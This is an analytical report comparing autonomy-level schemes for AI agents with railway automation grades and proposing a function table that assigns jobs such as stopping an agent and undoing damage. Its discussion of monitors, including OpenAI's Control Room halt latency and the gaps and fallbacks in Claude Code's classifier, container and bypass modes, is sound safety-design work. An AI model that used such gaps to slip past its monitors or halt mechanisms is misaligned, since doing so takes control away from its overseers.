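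At Level 4, people only watch for anomalies and intervene. Level 5 agents can set their own goals, and Reavis considers them unsuitable for businesses today.

Reavis is more practical about enforcement than the others, and calls a rule that keeps an agent out of live systems "meaningless" unless a technical control enforces it. Reavis also suggests that an agent could drop from Level 3 to Level 1 during a security incident, a simple fallback much like the Mexico City metro's rule for rain.

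Reavis invites discussion of the framework and asks whether a single system should have a single level, since it might deserve Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others. Reavis worries that varying the level within one system would make the framework unwieldy. The car standard lets the level vary by attaching it to the feature in use.

### What an agent can do and what its owner allows

A company can set an agent's permissions well below its capability, and a single scale doesn't show the difference. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) therefore uses two scales. Reviewers first rate what the agent can do, from C1 to C5. They then consider the risk, whether the agent's actions are reversible and who would be accountable, and choose an allowed level from A1 to A5.

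The paper describes two systems that the company has deployed. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each agent in it is rated C3, but the whole system is rated C4 because the agents together can diagnose a fault and plan a repair. The company limits the system to A3, where a supervisor approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data further along.

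The other system helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3, and the company allows it only A2, so it can advise but not act. Installing the wrong equipment at the bottom of a well is hard to undo.

These examples show that a large company can use two scales to explain its decisions. They are not evidence that the scales make agents safer, because Zheng and colleagues report no data on errors or incidents and do not compare these systems with ones that went through another process.

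The two scales are also less separate than they look. Zheng and colleagues give each capability level a maximum allowed level with the same number, so a C1 system can't go above A1. That would rule out a good deal of ordinary automation. The equipment on an unattended train can't reason about open-ended goals and would probably rate near the bottom for capability, but railways let it run trains all day because its task is narrow and the railway has guarded against much of what could go wrong. The paper does say that a less capable system may get more freedom "within a tightly constrained scope", which is hard to reconcile with the maximums in its table.

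A3 covers quite different arrangements, because an agent qualifies if a person approves its actions, if the actions are reversible, or if there is some way to limit the harm. One A3 agent might wait for permission before each change, while another makes hundreds of changes that someone could, in principle, undo.

Someone also has to notice that a change was wrong before they can undo it. Zheng and colleagues justify A3 for the data system partly on the grounds that its repairs are reversible, but one of the dangers they describe is a repair that silently lowers data quality.

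### Can anyone measure an agent's autonomy?

The autonomy certificates proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would need some measurement of this kind. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent never goes above a certain level. The body would test the agent and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, tools and environment. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a different environment.

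Tying the certificate to an environment keeps something like the car standard's operating conditions. It could also require frequent renewals, because developers often change an agent's tools.

The proposed test is less convincing. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks and places it at level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it fails, a user adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

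This test measures skill as much as autonomy. A coding agent that works all night without any human involvement but gets most of its repairs wrong would fail the first round and receive a low level. The essay's main argument is that autonomy and capability are separate, but its own test does not separate them.

Another approach is to read the code that controls the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) applies this to ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for agents. Three researchers rated each application low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how often they consult a person, and how easily someone can see what they are doing.

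Some of this information is easy to find in the code. For example, an AutoGen developer has to set human input to "always", "terminate" or "never". Eight of the ten applications got the highest rating for actions, generally because they could run any code, and seven got the highest rating for working without human input.

The five ratings are more informative than a single level. The applications Letta and GPT-Academic both rate high on actions, environment and how freely their agents can interact, but GPT-Academic's agents must always consult a user, while Letta's never have to. An average would obscure that difference, which is probably the one a user would most want to know.

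The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed least about what actions an agent can take, which matters a great deal for risk, and the score there was only 0.30. Developers often add their own tools, and a reviewer has to trace what each one allows. Cihon and colleagues also left out fallback, because it depends partly on how people run the agent after deployment and may not appear in the code.

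Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, calculate a continuous score from what an agent does while it runs. They count its tasks, N, the tasks it created for itself, N_I, and the tasks on which it consulted someone, N_C. The score is:

AS = w₁ × (N_I / N) + w₂ × (1 − N_C / N)

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and an organization can choose them to suit its work. Suppose a coding agent works on 20 tasks, four set by its user and 16 it created itself. If it consults the user on two of the 20, then with equal weights it scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85.

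Now suppose the agent divides the same work into 40 tasks. The user still set four of them and the agent still consults on two. The score rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.925, although the user's involvement has not changed. This makes the score risky for comparing two agents. It may still be useful for spotting changes in one agent over time, if that agent keeps dividing its work the same way.

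Trumpler and colleagues tried the score in 240 runs of the beer game, a supply-chain exercise in which a factory, distributor, wholesaler and retailer each try to hold enough stock without paying to store too much. An AI agent ran each company. The researchers varied the instructions to one agent at a time, at one extreme telling it to leave every decision to the user and at the other telling it to work entirely alone.

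Each 0.1 increase in the autonomy score was associated with costs about €21 lower for the distributor and about €7 higher for the retailer. The results for the factory and wholesaler were too noisy to distinguish from chance. Neither the distributor nor the retailer result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four companies, although a combined analysis found that the effect varied along the supply chain.

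A bigger problem with drawing lessons about oversight from this is that the simulated user approved every request and never offered advice. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that retailers may benefit from tighter human oversight, but no agent in the experiment had any real oversight. The runs show how different instructions changed the agents' ordering, but not what a competent person would have added. The score would have been the same whether the user read each request carefully or approved them all unread.

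### What a single level does well

Still, a single level is easy to remember and to put in a rule. The US Department of Transportation used the six SAE levels in its policy on automated vehicles, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Reavis proposes that a business owner could approve a Level 1 agent, while a Level 4 agent would need an executive's signature and perhaps a weekly review. Such rules would be much harder to write if they had to rely on a long description of each agent.

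*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses agent levels as a quick trigger within a fuller risk assessment, which seems sensible. It takes the five user roles and treats any agent whose user is only an observer as high risk. It also scores twelve other aspects, including reversibility and "blast radius", the number of people a failure could affect. A top score on any of these also makes the agent high risk, so a low average can't hide a serious danger.

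Liu and colleagues' rule is blunt, though, because it would rate an observer-level agent high risk even in a closed simulation where it can't affect the outside world. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that such an agent may be justifiable in that setting.

Kim and colleagues held a workshop with seven experts on cars and found that specialized terms make communication more efficient. They also found a mismatch between a standard written for engineers and the much wider public that hears about its levels in the news. They cite a survey, taken before the first Level 3 car went on sale in Europe, in which 92 per cent of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car.

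Experts can trip over the levels too. Kim and colleagues count lane keeping assistance as Level 1, whereas SAE excludes some types of it from the levels altogether. (Much of this is a matter of names, because a feature that steers continuously counts and one that only nudges the car back into its lane does not.)

Simplifying the levels is another remedy. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute uses three modes for the public. In assisted mode, the driver stays fully responsible. In automated mode, the vehicle is responsible, but the driver must take over when prompted. In autonomous mode, the driver does nothing. This list is shorter than SAE's six levels but still shows whether the driver must be ready to take over. However, Kim and colleagues doubt that anyone has found a clearly better replacement for the SAE levels.

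### One coding agent, three ratings

Suppose a company's coding agent edits code freely in a test environment. It needs a person's approval to release anything to the live service, and an automatic monitor checks its commands. The three schemes that rank a person's involvement would probably rate it like this:

| Scheme | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | 4, on a scale of 1 to 5 | The user only approves consequential actions |
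| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3, on a scale of A.0 to A.5 | The agent does most tasks alone but needs a person for the critical decision |
| Reavis | 3 for editing and 1 for releasing, on a scale of 0 to 5 | The agent edits within a boundary, and a person approves each release |

A company that banned agents above level 3 would reject this one under the first scheme and allow it under the other two. People could also disagree about the agent's rating within a single scheme. For example, someone could rate it A.4 by treating the test environment as the "certain circumstances" in which it does everything alone.

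The schemes disagree partly because they measure different things. Reavis's split rating is the most informative, since it shows that the agent has a lot of freedom in one place and very little in another. But all three leave out facts that would matter more than the number if something went wrong.

This agent would get the same ratings at two companies with different safeguards. At one company, the monitor blocks dangerous commands, an on-call engineer can shut the agent down at any hour, and a named team restores the service from backups that it tests every month. At the other, the monitor only writes warnings to a log that somebody reads on Monday, the one person who knows how to stop the agent is on holiday, and nobody has checked the backups.

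The schemes do discuss ways of stopping an agent, but mostly at levels above this agent's. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* requires an emergency off-switch at level 5, and Reavis requires a fast "kill switch" at Level 4. This agent is at level 4 in the first scheme and Level 3 in the second. Reavis also wants a way to pause or cancel an approved plan at Level 2, which would presumably still apply at Level 3. Neither rating shows who would use the switch or how long it would take them.

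Stopping the agent may not be enough, either. If someone halts it halfway through a release, the live service might be running new code with an old database. A Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, but none of the three schemes covers what the equivalent would be for an agent or who has to bring it about.

If the company removed the monitor, all three ratings would stay the same, as long as something else kept the agent out of the live service. Similarly, emergency braking does not change the SAE level, but every SAE level makes either the driver or the system responsible for watching the road. In the test environment, the monitor may be the only thing watching this agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that another AI system or mechanism can control an agent, but their level definitions mention only the principal.

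Repair gets the least attention. Zheng and colleagues ask whether an action is reversible, and count a coding agent's saved changes as reversible because the company can go back to an earlier version. Liu and colleagues score reversibility from one to three, and Reavis recommends checkpoints for undoing approved plans. All of these concern whether a repair is possible. If a faulty release alters customers' records over a weekend, going back to the old code won't correct the records, and none of the ratings specifies who must correct them.

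## What would a function table for AI agents look like?

A function table for AI agents would have separate rows for repair and the other jobs that a single autonomy level leaves out, and would name who holds each one. The table below is original to this report and follows the form of the IEC's list of train functions. No published scheme for agents seems to have used that list as a model.

| Function | Example for a coding agent | Nearest job on a railway |
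|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Ask the agent to fix a fault in the checkout page | Choose the timetable |
| Plan the work | Decide which files to change, and in what order | Work out how fast to go along the route |
| Choose the next action | Pick the next command | Decide when to accelerate or brake |
| Carry it out | Run the command | Work the motors and brakes |
| Keep actions within permitted limits | Block changes to the live service | Ensure a safe speed |
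| Authorize irreversible actions | Approve the deletion of old records | Ensure that it is safe to start |
| Detect mistakes in the work | Notice that the new code miscalculates tax | Supervise the train's condition |
| Detect hostile input | Notice instructions that someone has planted in a web page | Watch for people on the track |
| Judge whether the task is done | Accept the repair | Confirm that the train has stopped at the platform |
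| Stop the agent | Halt it during a release | Apply the emergency brake |
| Undo damage | Restore deleted records | None |
| Answer to people affected | Explain the fault to customers and compensate them | Answer for an accident |

Some entries in the rail column are only loose matches, and the rows could be divided differently. The table has twelve rows, the same number as the IEC's 2005 list, but this is a coincidence. Mistakes and hostile input could share a row, for instance. Hostile input is text someone plants where the agent will read it, to make the agent do something its user doesn't want. It has its own row because a safeguard that catches planted instructions may not catch a wrong sum.

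Undoing damage has no real equivalent on a railway, which can rescue passengers but can't undo a collision. A company can often restore deleted files from a backup, so some automation that would be reckless on a train is tolerable in software. This applies only where the damage stays inside the company's own systems, because nobody can make a customer's address private again once an agent has published it.

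### Four parties instead of two

The IEC divides work between staff and the technical system. The agent table divides both of these again.

On the technical side, the parties are the agent and the technical safeguard. The safeguard has to be a separate mechanism from the agent, in keeping with the rail rule that protection is separate from driving. An instruction to the agent doesn't count as a safeguard, so if a company has no other control, the entry for keeping within limits is "agent".

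The parties on the human side are the user and supervising staff, who work for the company that deploys the agent or for its developer. The table separates the two because of the Kashii Line, where the IEC table could not show that an attendant had replaced the driver. A user at the keyboard and an administrator who oversees a thousand users also have very different views of an agent.

The agent table follows two more rules from rail. ERA marks each main-line requirement as mandatory or optional at each grade, and the agent table uses "(must)" for a function that the agent or safeguard has to perform in a given setting. Where an entry names a person, that person is responsible but may use software to help. The table therefore sets a minimum, as the rail table does, and a company can add a second monitor without changing any entry.

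The last row should never name the agent or a safeguard, because a company that deploys an agent remains responsible for it, just as a transport authority remains responsible for its railway even at GoA4.

### Why fallback and time need columns

A fallback column records what happens when the normal holder of a function fails. After two computers failed on the Kelana Jaya line, people took over the job of keeping trains apart but lacked the means to do it. For an agent, the fallback could be another person, a second safeguard or a rule that nothing runs until the first safeguard works again.

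The attendant at Taichung had the job of stopping the train but not enough seconds to do it, so the table also needs a column for time to act. Whoever has to stop an agent can prevent damage only if

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(halt) < t(damage)

where the first three are the times needed for each step and the last is the time between the first sign of trouble and the damage.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a figure for one of these terms. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards at three stages: research, internal use, and public release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has got online. A halt order stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds.

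OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out the order. It tracks the research jobs in which models generate output, including training, evaluation and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how a halt works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
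2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of permissions that the software consults in the third step. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. Control Room also has a fallback. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no more output until it is working again.

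The 35 seconds begin only after someone or something has decided to intervene. If a monitor took one minute to notice a problem and an employee took five to decide what to do, the whole response would take six minutes and 35 seconds, and the halt would be less than a tenth of it. When the monitor pauses a job by itself, the decision takes hardly any time, so the halt is a much larger share of the response. An agent that issued a command every five seconds could issue up to seven more during the halt.

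Stopping the output also may not stop its effects. A command the model has already issued, such as one to copy a large database, could presumably keep running on another computer. The "stop" entry should therefore specify what stops.

Some problems take longer to notice because no single action reveals them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused employees' access, then added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before restoring limited access. A safeguard that checks one command at a time may act within a second but still miss a problem that only becomes visible over several hours.

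The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's research jobs. The company's public services run on a different, more centralized architecture with separate means of taking a model offline, so the figure doesn't belong in a table for a commercial agent.

### One coding agent in three settings

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic that people mostly run in a terminal or a code editor. Its users choose among several permission modes, which determine what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documents these three, among others:

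- In Manual mode, the agent can read files but has to ask the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.
- In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Since a recent version, most interactive sessions start in this mode.
- In bypass mode, actions run at once with almost no checks. Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine, which is a software enclosure separated from the rest of the computer.

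The next table fills in the twelve functions for each mode. Entries in italics are inferences from how the modes work, and the rest follow Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026.

| Function | Manual mode | Auto mode | Bypass mode in a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | User | User | User |
| Plan the work | Agent (must) | Agent (must) | Agent (must) |
| Choose the next action | Agent (must) | Agent (must) | Agent (must) |
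| Carry it out | Agent (must), mostly after approval | Agent (must) | Agent (must) |
| Keep actions within permitted limits | User | Safeguard (must): the classifier | Safeguard (must): the container |
| Authorize irreversible actions | User | Safeguard (must), or a user who names the action | Agent, except for a few deletions that the user confirms |
| Detect mistakes in the work | *User, before each change* | *Agent, then user afterwards* | *Agent, then user afterwards* |
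| Detect hostile input | *User* | Safeguard (must) | *Agent* |
| Judge whether the task is done | *User* | *Agent*, but a person approves code before the agent merges it | *Agent, then user afterwards* |
| Stop the agent | *User* | *User* | *User, if anyone is watching* |
| Undo damage | *User* | *User* | *User, by discarding the container* |
| Answer to people affected | *Deploying company's staff* | *Deploying company's staff* | *Deploying company's staff* |

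The unmarked "agent" entries in the last column are the worrying ones. In bypass mode, for example, recognizing hostile input falls to the agent only because no one else is assigned to do it, and nothing requires the agent to do it either.

#### Manual mode

If the user also takes on the staff's duty to answer for damage, as someone working alone would, the user is responsible for nine of the twelve functions in Manual mode. That is a lot for one person, and the table shows only who is responsible for each function, not how well they perform it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 per cent of requests, which could mean that the agent rarely proposes anything bad or that people have stopped checking.

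A company can use "deny" rules to block particular tools or commands in every mode. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains how developers can store such settings with the code, so that everyone in the organization shares them. Because the rules are optional, the entry for keeping within limits is still "user".

#### Auto mode

Auto mode sends only some of the agent's actions to the classifier. Rules that the user or company wrote beforehand decide most of the actions they cover. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder usually go ahead without review, apart from changes to sensitive files such as the agent's own settings. The classifier reviews most of the rest, mainly commands and network access. If it blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for another way to do the task.

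By default, the classifier blocks releases to a live service, mass deletions from cloud storage and code merges that no person has approved. A user can lift some of these blocks by naming the exact action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch of code it would overwrite. General permission isn't enough, and each approval normally covers one action.

Anthropic partly separates driving from protection. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the contents of files or web pages the agent has read, so text planted there can't reach it directly. Another check scans that material before the agent reads it. If the agent delegates work to a helper agent, the classifier reviews the assignment, then the helper's actions, then its report. The main agent still receives a suspicious report, but with a warning.

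But the separation is weaker than on a railway, where train protection checks a measured speed against a calculated limit. The classifier is an AI model from the same company, and in some sessions it can be the same model doing the work. The two copies have different instructions and receive different material, but they could still miss the same problems.

The classifier also doesn't check whether the code is correct. If the agent's edit to a file in the project folder makes the checkout page charge too little tax, the edit may never reach the classifier. This column therefore lists different holders for mistakes and hostile input.

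The "(must)" mark helps distinguish a user's instruction from a deny rule, two safeguards that look alike. A user can tell the agent not to release anything before a review, and the classifier will block releases accordingly. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time to find that instruction, and the software may drop the message when it condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee, so only the deny rule should be marked "(must)".

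#### Bypass mode in a container

In bypass mode, the container provides most of the protection by limiting what an action can reach. It works a little like a wall between a platform and the track, but only if the container holds nothing valuable and gives no access to anything valuable outside it.

The person who starts the agent has to provide the container. Anthropic lists one as a requirement for running fully unattended, and on Linux and macOS the software won't start in this mode with full administrator rights unless it detects an isolated environment. Otherwise, the main safeguard is a warning. The first time someone starts an interactive session with this mode enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without checks, and the program closes if they decline. That agreement is between the user and Anthropic and doesn't help a customer whose records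 the agent has deleted, so the last row still names the deploying company.

Under ERA's rule, a main-line train must be able to run at the highest grade that both the train and the line support, so the grade depends on the line as well as the train's equipment. Similarly, the same software in bypass mode can be reasonable to run in a sealed container but reckless to run on a laptop that holds the company's passwords. The column heading therefore has to name both the mode and the environment.

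#### Fallbacks and times

Anthropic documents several fallbacks, some of them with a number attached.

| Mode | What happens first | Fallback | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The agent asks for approval | It waits for the user | No limit |
| Manual, with nobody at the keyboard | The agent needs approval | The software denies the action unless a rule or program approves it | None |
| Auto | The classifier gives no verdict | The software denies the action | None needed, since nothing has run |
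| Auto | The classifier blocks 3 actions in a row, or 20 in total | The user approves actions by hand | No limit |
| Auto or bypass, in a terminal | The agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder | The software denies the deletion if the user doesn't answer | Two minutes |

The two-minute countdown shows how much a fallback can matter. If the user doesn't respond, the deletion doesn't happen, and the agent gets a suggestion for what to do instead and carries on. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three unanswered requests, the software immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. On the Docklands railway, an unanswered passenger alarm lets the train continue to the next station. These opposite fallbacks are both sensible because it is better for a train to stop at a platform than in a tunnel, and leaving a folder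 undeleted does no harm.

When auto mode runs unattended, there may be no user to take over after repeated blocks. The agent keeps working without running the blocked action, so a function table that listed "user" as the fallback would be wrong for that run.

None of these times covers stopping an agent that has already started something. Permission modes govern what happens before an action, which is the easier problem, as it was at Taichung while the train was still at the platform. A company that leaves an agent in a container overnight would have to decide for itself who can stop it and how soon. Supervising staff have some control, because administrators can disable auto mode or bypass mode for the whole organization and Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its own servers. But these controls only change the rules for a session, and they don't replace a person watching the agent the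 way control centre staff watch trains.

### Grades or profiles?

The rail grades work as a scale because they are nested, meaning that no function returns to staff at a higher grade. The three Claude Code settings can be nested too if the agent and the safeguard count as one technical system. In Manual mode, that system alone plans, chooses actions and carries them out. In auto mode, it also has sole charge of keeping actions within limits and detecting hostile input. In bypass mode, it keeps those five functions and takes over nearly all of the authorizing. Anthropic seems to see an order too, since its *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls auto mode a "middle path" between asking about everything and skipping the checks.

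Once the table separates the agent from the safeguard, the modes no longer form a single scale of increasing automation. Authority to approve irreversible actions passes from the user to the safeguard and then to the agent. On a railway, that last step would be like removing train protection at the highest grade and letting the driving system decide what speed is safe. Bypass mode compensates by confining the agent. It replaces one kind of protection with another, so it can't be described as auto mode with more automation.

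Other settings are even harder to place. Claude Code has a mode called "don't ask", meant for automated testing and other restricted environments, in which the agent can take only actions that someone has approved beforehand or that need no approval. The software denies everything else and never waits for a person. This mode belongs near the top, beside bypass mode, if modes are ranked by how little a person does during the run, but near the bottom if they are ranked by what the agent may do.

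A company can also run auto mode inside a container, which Anthropic suggests for extra protection. The agent is then restricted by both a classifier and the container. Giving this setup a number between those for auto and bypass would be misleading, because it is more protected than either mode.

These settings are therefore profiles, and the evidence here doesn't justify numbered grades. If each of the twelve functions has one of four possible holders, there are 4^12, or about 16.8 million, ways to divide the work, and more if functions can be shared, though most would be absurd. Railways have largely automated their functions in the same order, but nothing yet forces AI developers to do so. Until they do, a single number wouldn't show which functions have been automated.

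A profile with more automation is not necessarily less safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents the move away from manual approval partly as a way to catch more of the dangerous commands. If that is right, the user listed in the Manual column was a weaker safeguard than the table suggests.

Profiles are harder to remember than levels, but a company can write short rules about single rows. It might forbid any setting that lets the agent authorize its own irreversible actions outside a container. That rule would allow auto mode on an ordinary computer and bypass mode in a sealed container, and it wouldn't depend on which scale the company used.

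A profile also has to specify the setting in use. A Claude Code user can switch from Manual to auto mode with a few keystrokes, and auto mode goes back to asking for approval after repeated blocks. A company that records only the starting mode may therefore misdescribe most of a long session.

### The nearest published tables

*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) has the closest thing to a function table in the literature on agents. It sets five levels of autonomy against four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to divide it into smaller ones, to start new tasks, and to reorganize the team by changing who takes part and how the work flows.

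| Level | Carry out | Divide | Start new tasks | Reorganize | People's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0, passive tool | No | No | No | No | Make every decision |
| AL1, suggestive assistant | Suggests only | No | No | No | Confirm anything they use |
| AL2, delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No | Depends on the context |
| AL3, proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its assigned work | No | Approve critical decisions |
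| AL4, autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Oversee |

These columns nest, so the levels do form grades in the rail sense, partly because the table has only four functions, all concerned with directing and doing the work. The number of authorities rises from none at AL0 and AL1 to one, three and four at the levels above. The jump from one to three leaves no level for an agent that may divide its task but not start anything new.

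Hasan and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as something that varies with the task, the context and the way the team works together. They illustrate this with a tool that writes software requirements, in which AI agents act as product owner, developer, tester and manager. While the product owner agent drafts the requirements, the developer and tester agents only make suggestions, so they are at AL1. When the team ranks the requirements, the developer and tester agents each produce their own list, which moves them up to AL2 even though the agents themselves haven't changed.

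The example is worked out on paper, and Hasan and colleagues call their work a vision paper, with case studies still to come. Their model can include a rule that a person must approve a release, but that rule is separate from the table of levels, which has no column for safeguards, fallbacks or time. Claude Code probably fits AL3 in both Manual and auto mode, because it plans and divides its own work while a person can still decide critical matters. In bypass mode it has much the same authority over the work, but people no longer approve most critical decisions, so no level fits well.

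(The idea of rating functions separately is much older than AI agents. Hasan and colleagues compare their levels with a ten-point scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978, and which Parasuraman and colleagues applied in 2000 to four types of function.)

In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026), an architect at IBM, proposes a design for large companies in which an AI component can suggest an action but never authorize it. A second component decides whether to allow the action, a third issues the authorization, and a fourth checks it before anything runs. Goujon also includes a RACI matrix, which records who is responsible for a piece of work, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform.

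Goujon's separation is finer than the agent table's single row for authorizing irreversible actions, so it can expose a weak point that the row would miss, such as a sound decision that another component fails to enforce. The guarantee that every action has an authorization holds only if there is a working check on every route by which the agent could act, nobody has stolen the keys, and the action is identical to the one the check approved. A company could use those conditions to decide whether a safeguard's "(must)" is justified.

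Goujon's model is conceptual and reports no measurements. Its targets include fixing faults in under a minute, which nobody has yet tested. It also requires that every action an agent takes on its own be reversible, which would make "undo damage" a mandatory row. Anthropic's permission modes require less. In auto mode, the classifier by default blocks commands that would destroy files from before the session or discard unsaved work. This helps keep recovery possible, but a person still has to notice the damage and repair it. Taken literally, Goujon's rule would also stop an agent from sending an email on its own, since the recipient may read it before anyone can take it back.

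## What are the strongest objections to describing agents by function?

Objections to dividing work between people and machines by function are much older than AI agents. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, a group of American psychologists led by Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better. The list is still in use, and *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints and defends it.

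According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly and with force, doing routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. A designer who took this literally would automate everything machines are better at and leave the rest to people.

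Parts of Fitts's list are plainly out of date. It assigns improvisation to humans, for example, but coding agents now improvise routinely. Fitts and colleagues had warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and in 1962 Fitts called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". A function table for agents avoids this problem because it records who is responsible for a job, regardless of who might do it better.

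Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles. Their ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether. (Claude Code's two-minute countdown before deleting a critical folder is the reverse of level 6, because there silence means no.)

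In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have a different level of automation. These stages already form a small function table, but none of them covers stopping the machine or repairing what it has done.

### Moving one job changes the others

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), reject this approach altogether. They argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills, so a designer can't replace a person with a machine and expect everything else to stay the same. They would ask how to make people and machines "get along together" rather than who does what.

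Suppose a company lets an agent write its database queries. In a function table, one entry changes from "user" to "agent". The developer now reads queries instead of writing them, has to learn to spot queries that are plausible but wrong, and slowly forgets how the database is organized. The table leaves out all of these changes, just as the IEC table left out the hidden roles of Helsinki's metro drivers.

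*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions, the hardest part of the job, but gets less practice at handling them. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) presents a related "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes the person overseeing it less likely to be ready to take over. The earlier report by Fitts and colleagues had already urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down.

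The best reply to Dekker and Woods comes from Gavan Lintern, cited by de Winter and Dodou, who argued that nobody who wants to work with engineers can abandon the question of function allocation. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of teamwork don't tell a designer whether to automate a particular function. This seems right, because someone has to decide whether an agent may delete records without asking, and a goal like "get along together" doesn't answer that question.

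A table can also include some of the work that automation creates. In a text published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan breaks supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The twelve-row agent table covers planning, monitoring and intervening. It has no row for setting the agent up (including writing its standing instructions and permissions), working out why it failed, or preventing the same failure from happening again. A company could fix these omissions by adding three rows.

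Extra rows still wouldn't show whether people can do the jobs assigned to them in the table. This matters most in the fallback column, where "user" implies the user could take over. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), tested different divisions of work in a simulated control task. People performed best when the computer carried out the chosen actions while it worked, but when it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

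Dekker and Woods therefore have a good case against using a table to decide what to automate, but a weaker one against using it to record what a company has decided. A company that lists a person as a fallback should occasionally have that person do the job by hand, much as a railway has to keep some drivers in practice.

### Does dividing work by function predict anything?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that levels of automation can predict how well people will perform. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* reexamines a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that found levels of automation affected performance across 18 studies, only four of which included participants other than students.

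Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, to those four studies. Under routine conditions, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance on the main task (on a scale from −1 to 1) was zero in three studies, −0.816 in one and 1 in another. Their own operators understood the state of the plant better with more automation, the opposite of what Endsley's conundrum would suggest.

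With only five studies, each comparing only a few levels, a correlation of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. But the results still make it hard to believe that a general rule holds for skilled people doing complicated work.

The paper replied to David Kaber, Endsley's coauthor on the 1999 experiment, who had defended levels while admitting that the evidence for them was inconsistent. Kaber argued that levels are handy, that researchers should make them more detailed, and that nobody should discard them without a replacement. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defends the approach and proposes simplifying and elaborating the four-stage model to meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design.

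Jamieson and Skraaning see no reason why more detail should lead to better predictions after 65 years of trying. They also doubt that separate scales for each stage or function would help, since researchers might end up describing one unique arrangement after another. Function tables for agents do describe unique arrangements in this way. A table for Claude Code in auto mode, for example, won't predict how many mistakes a developer will notice afterwards.

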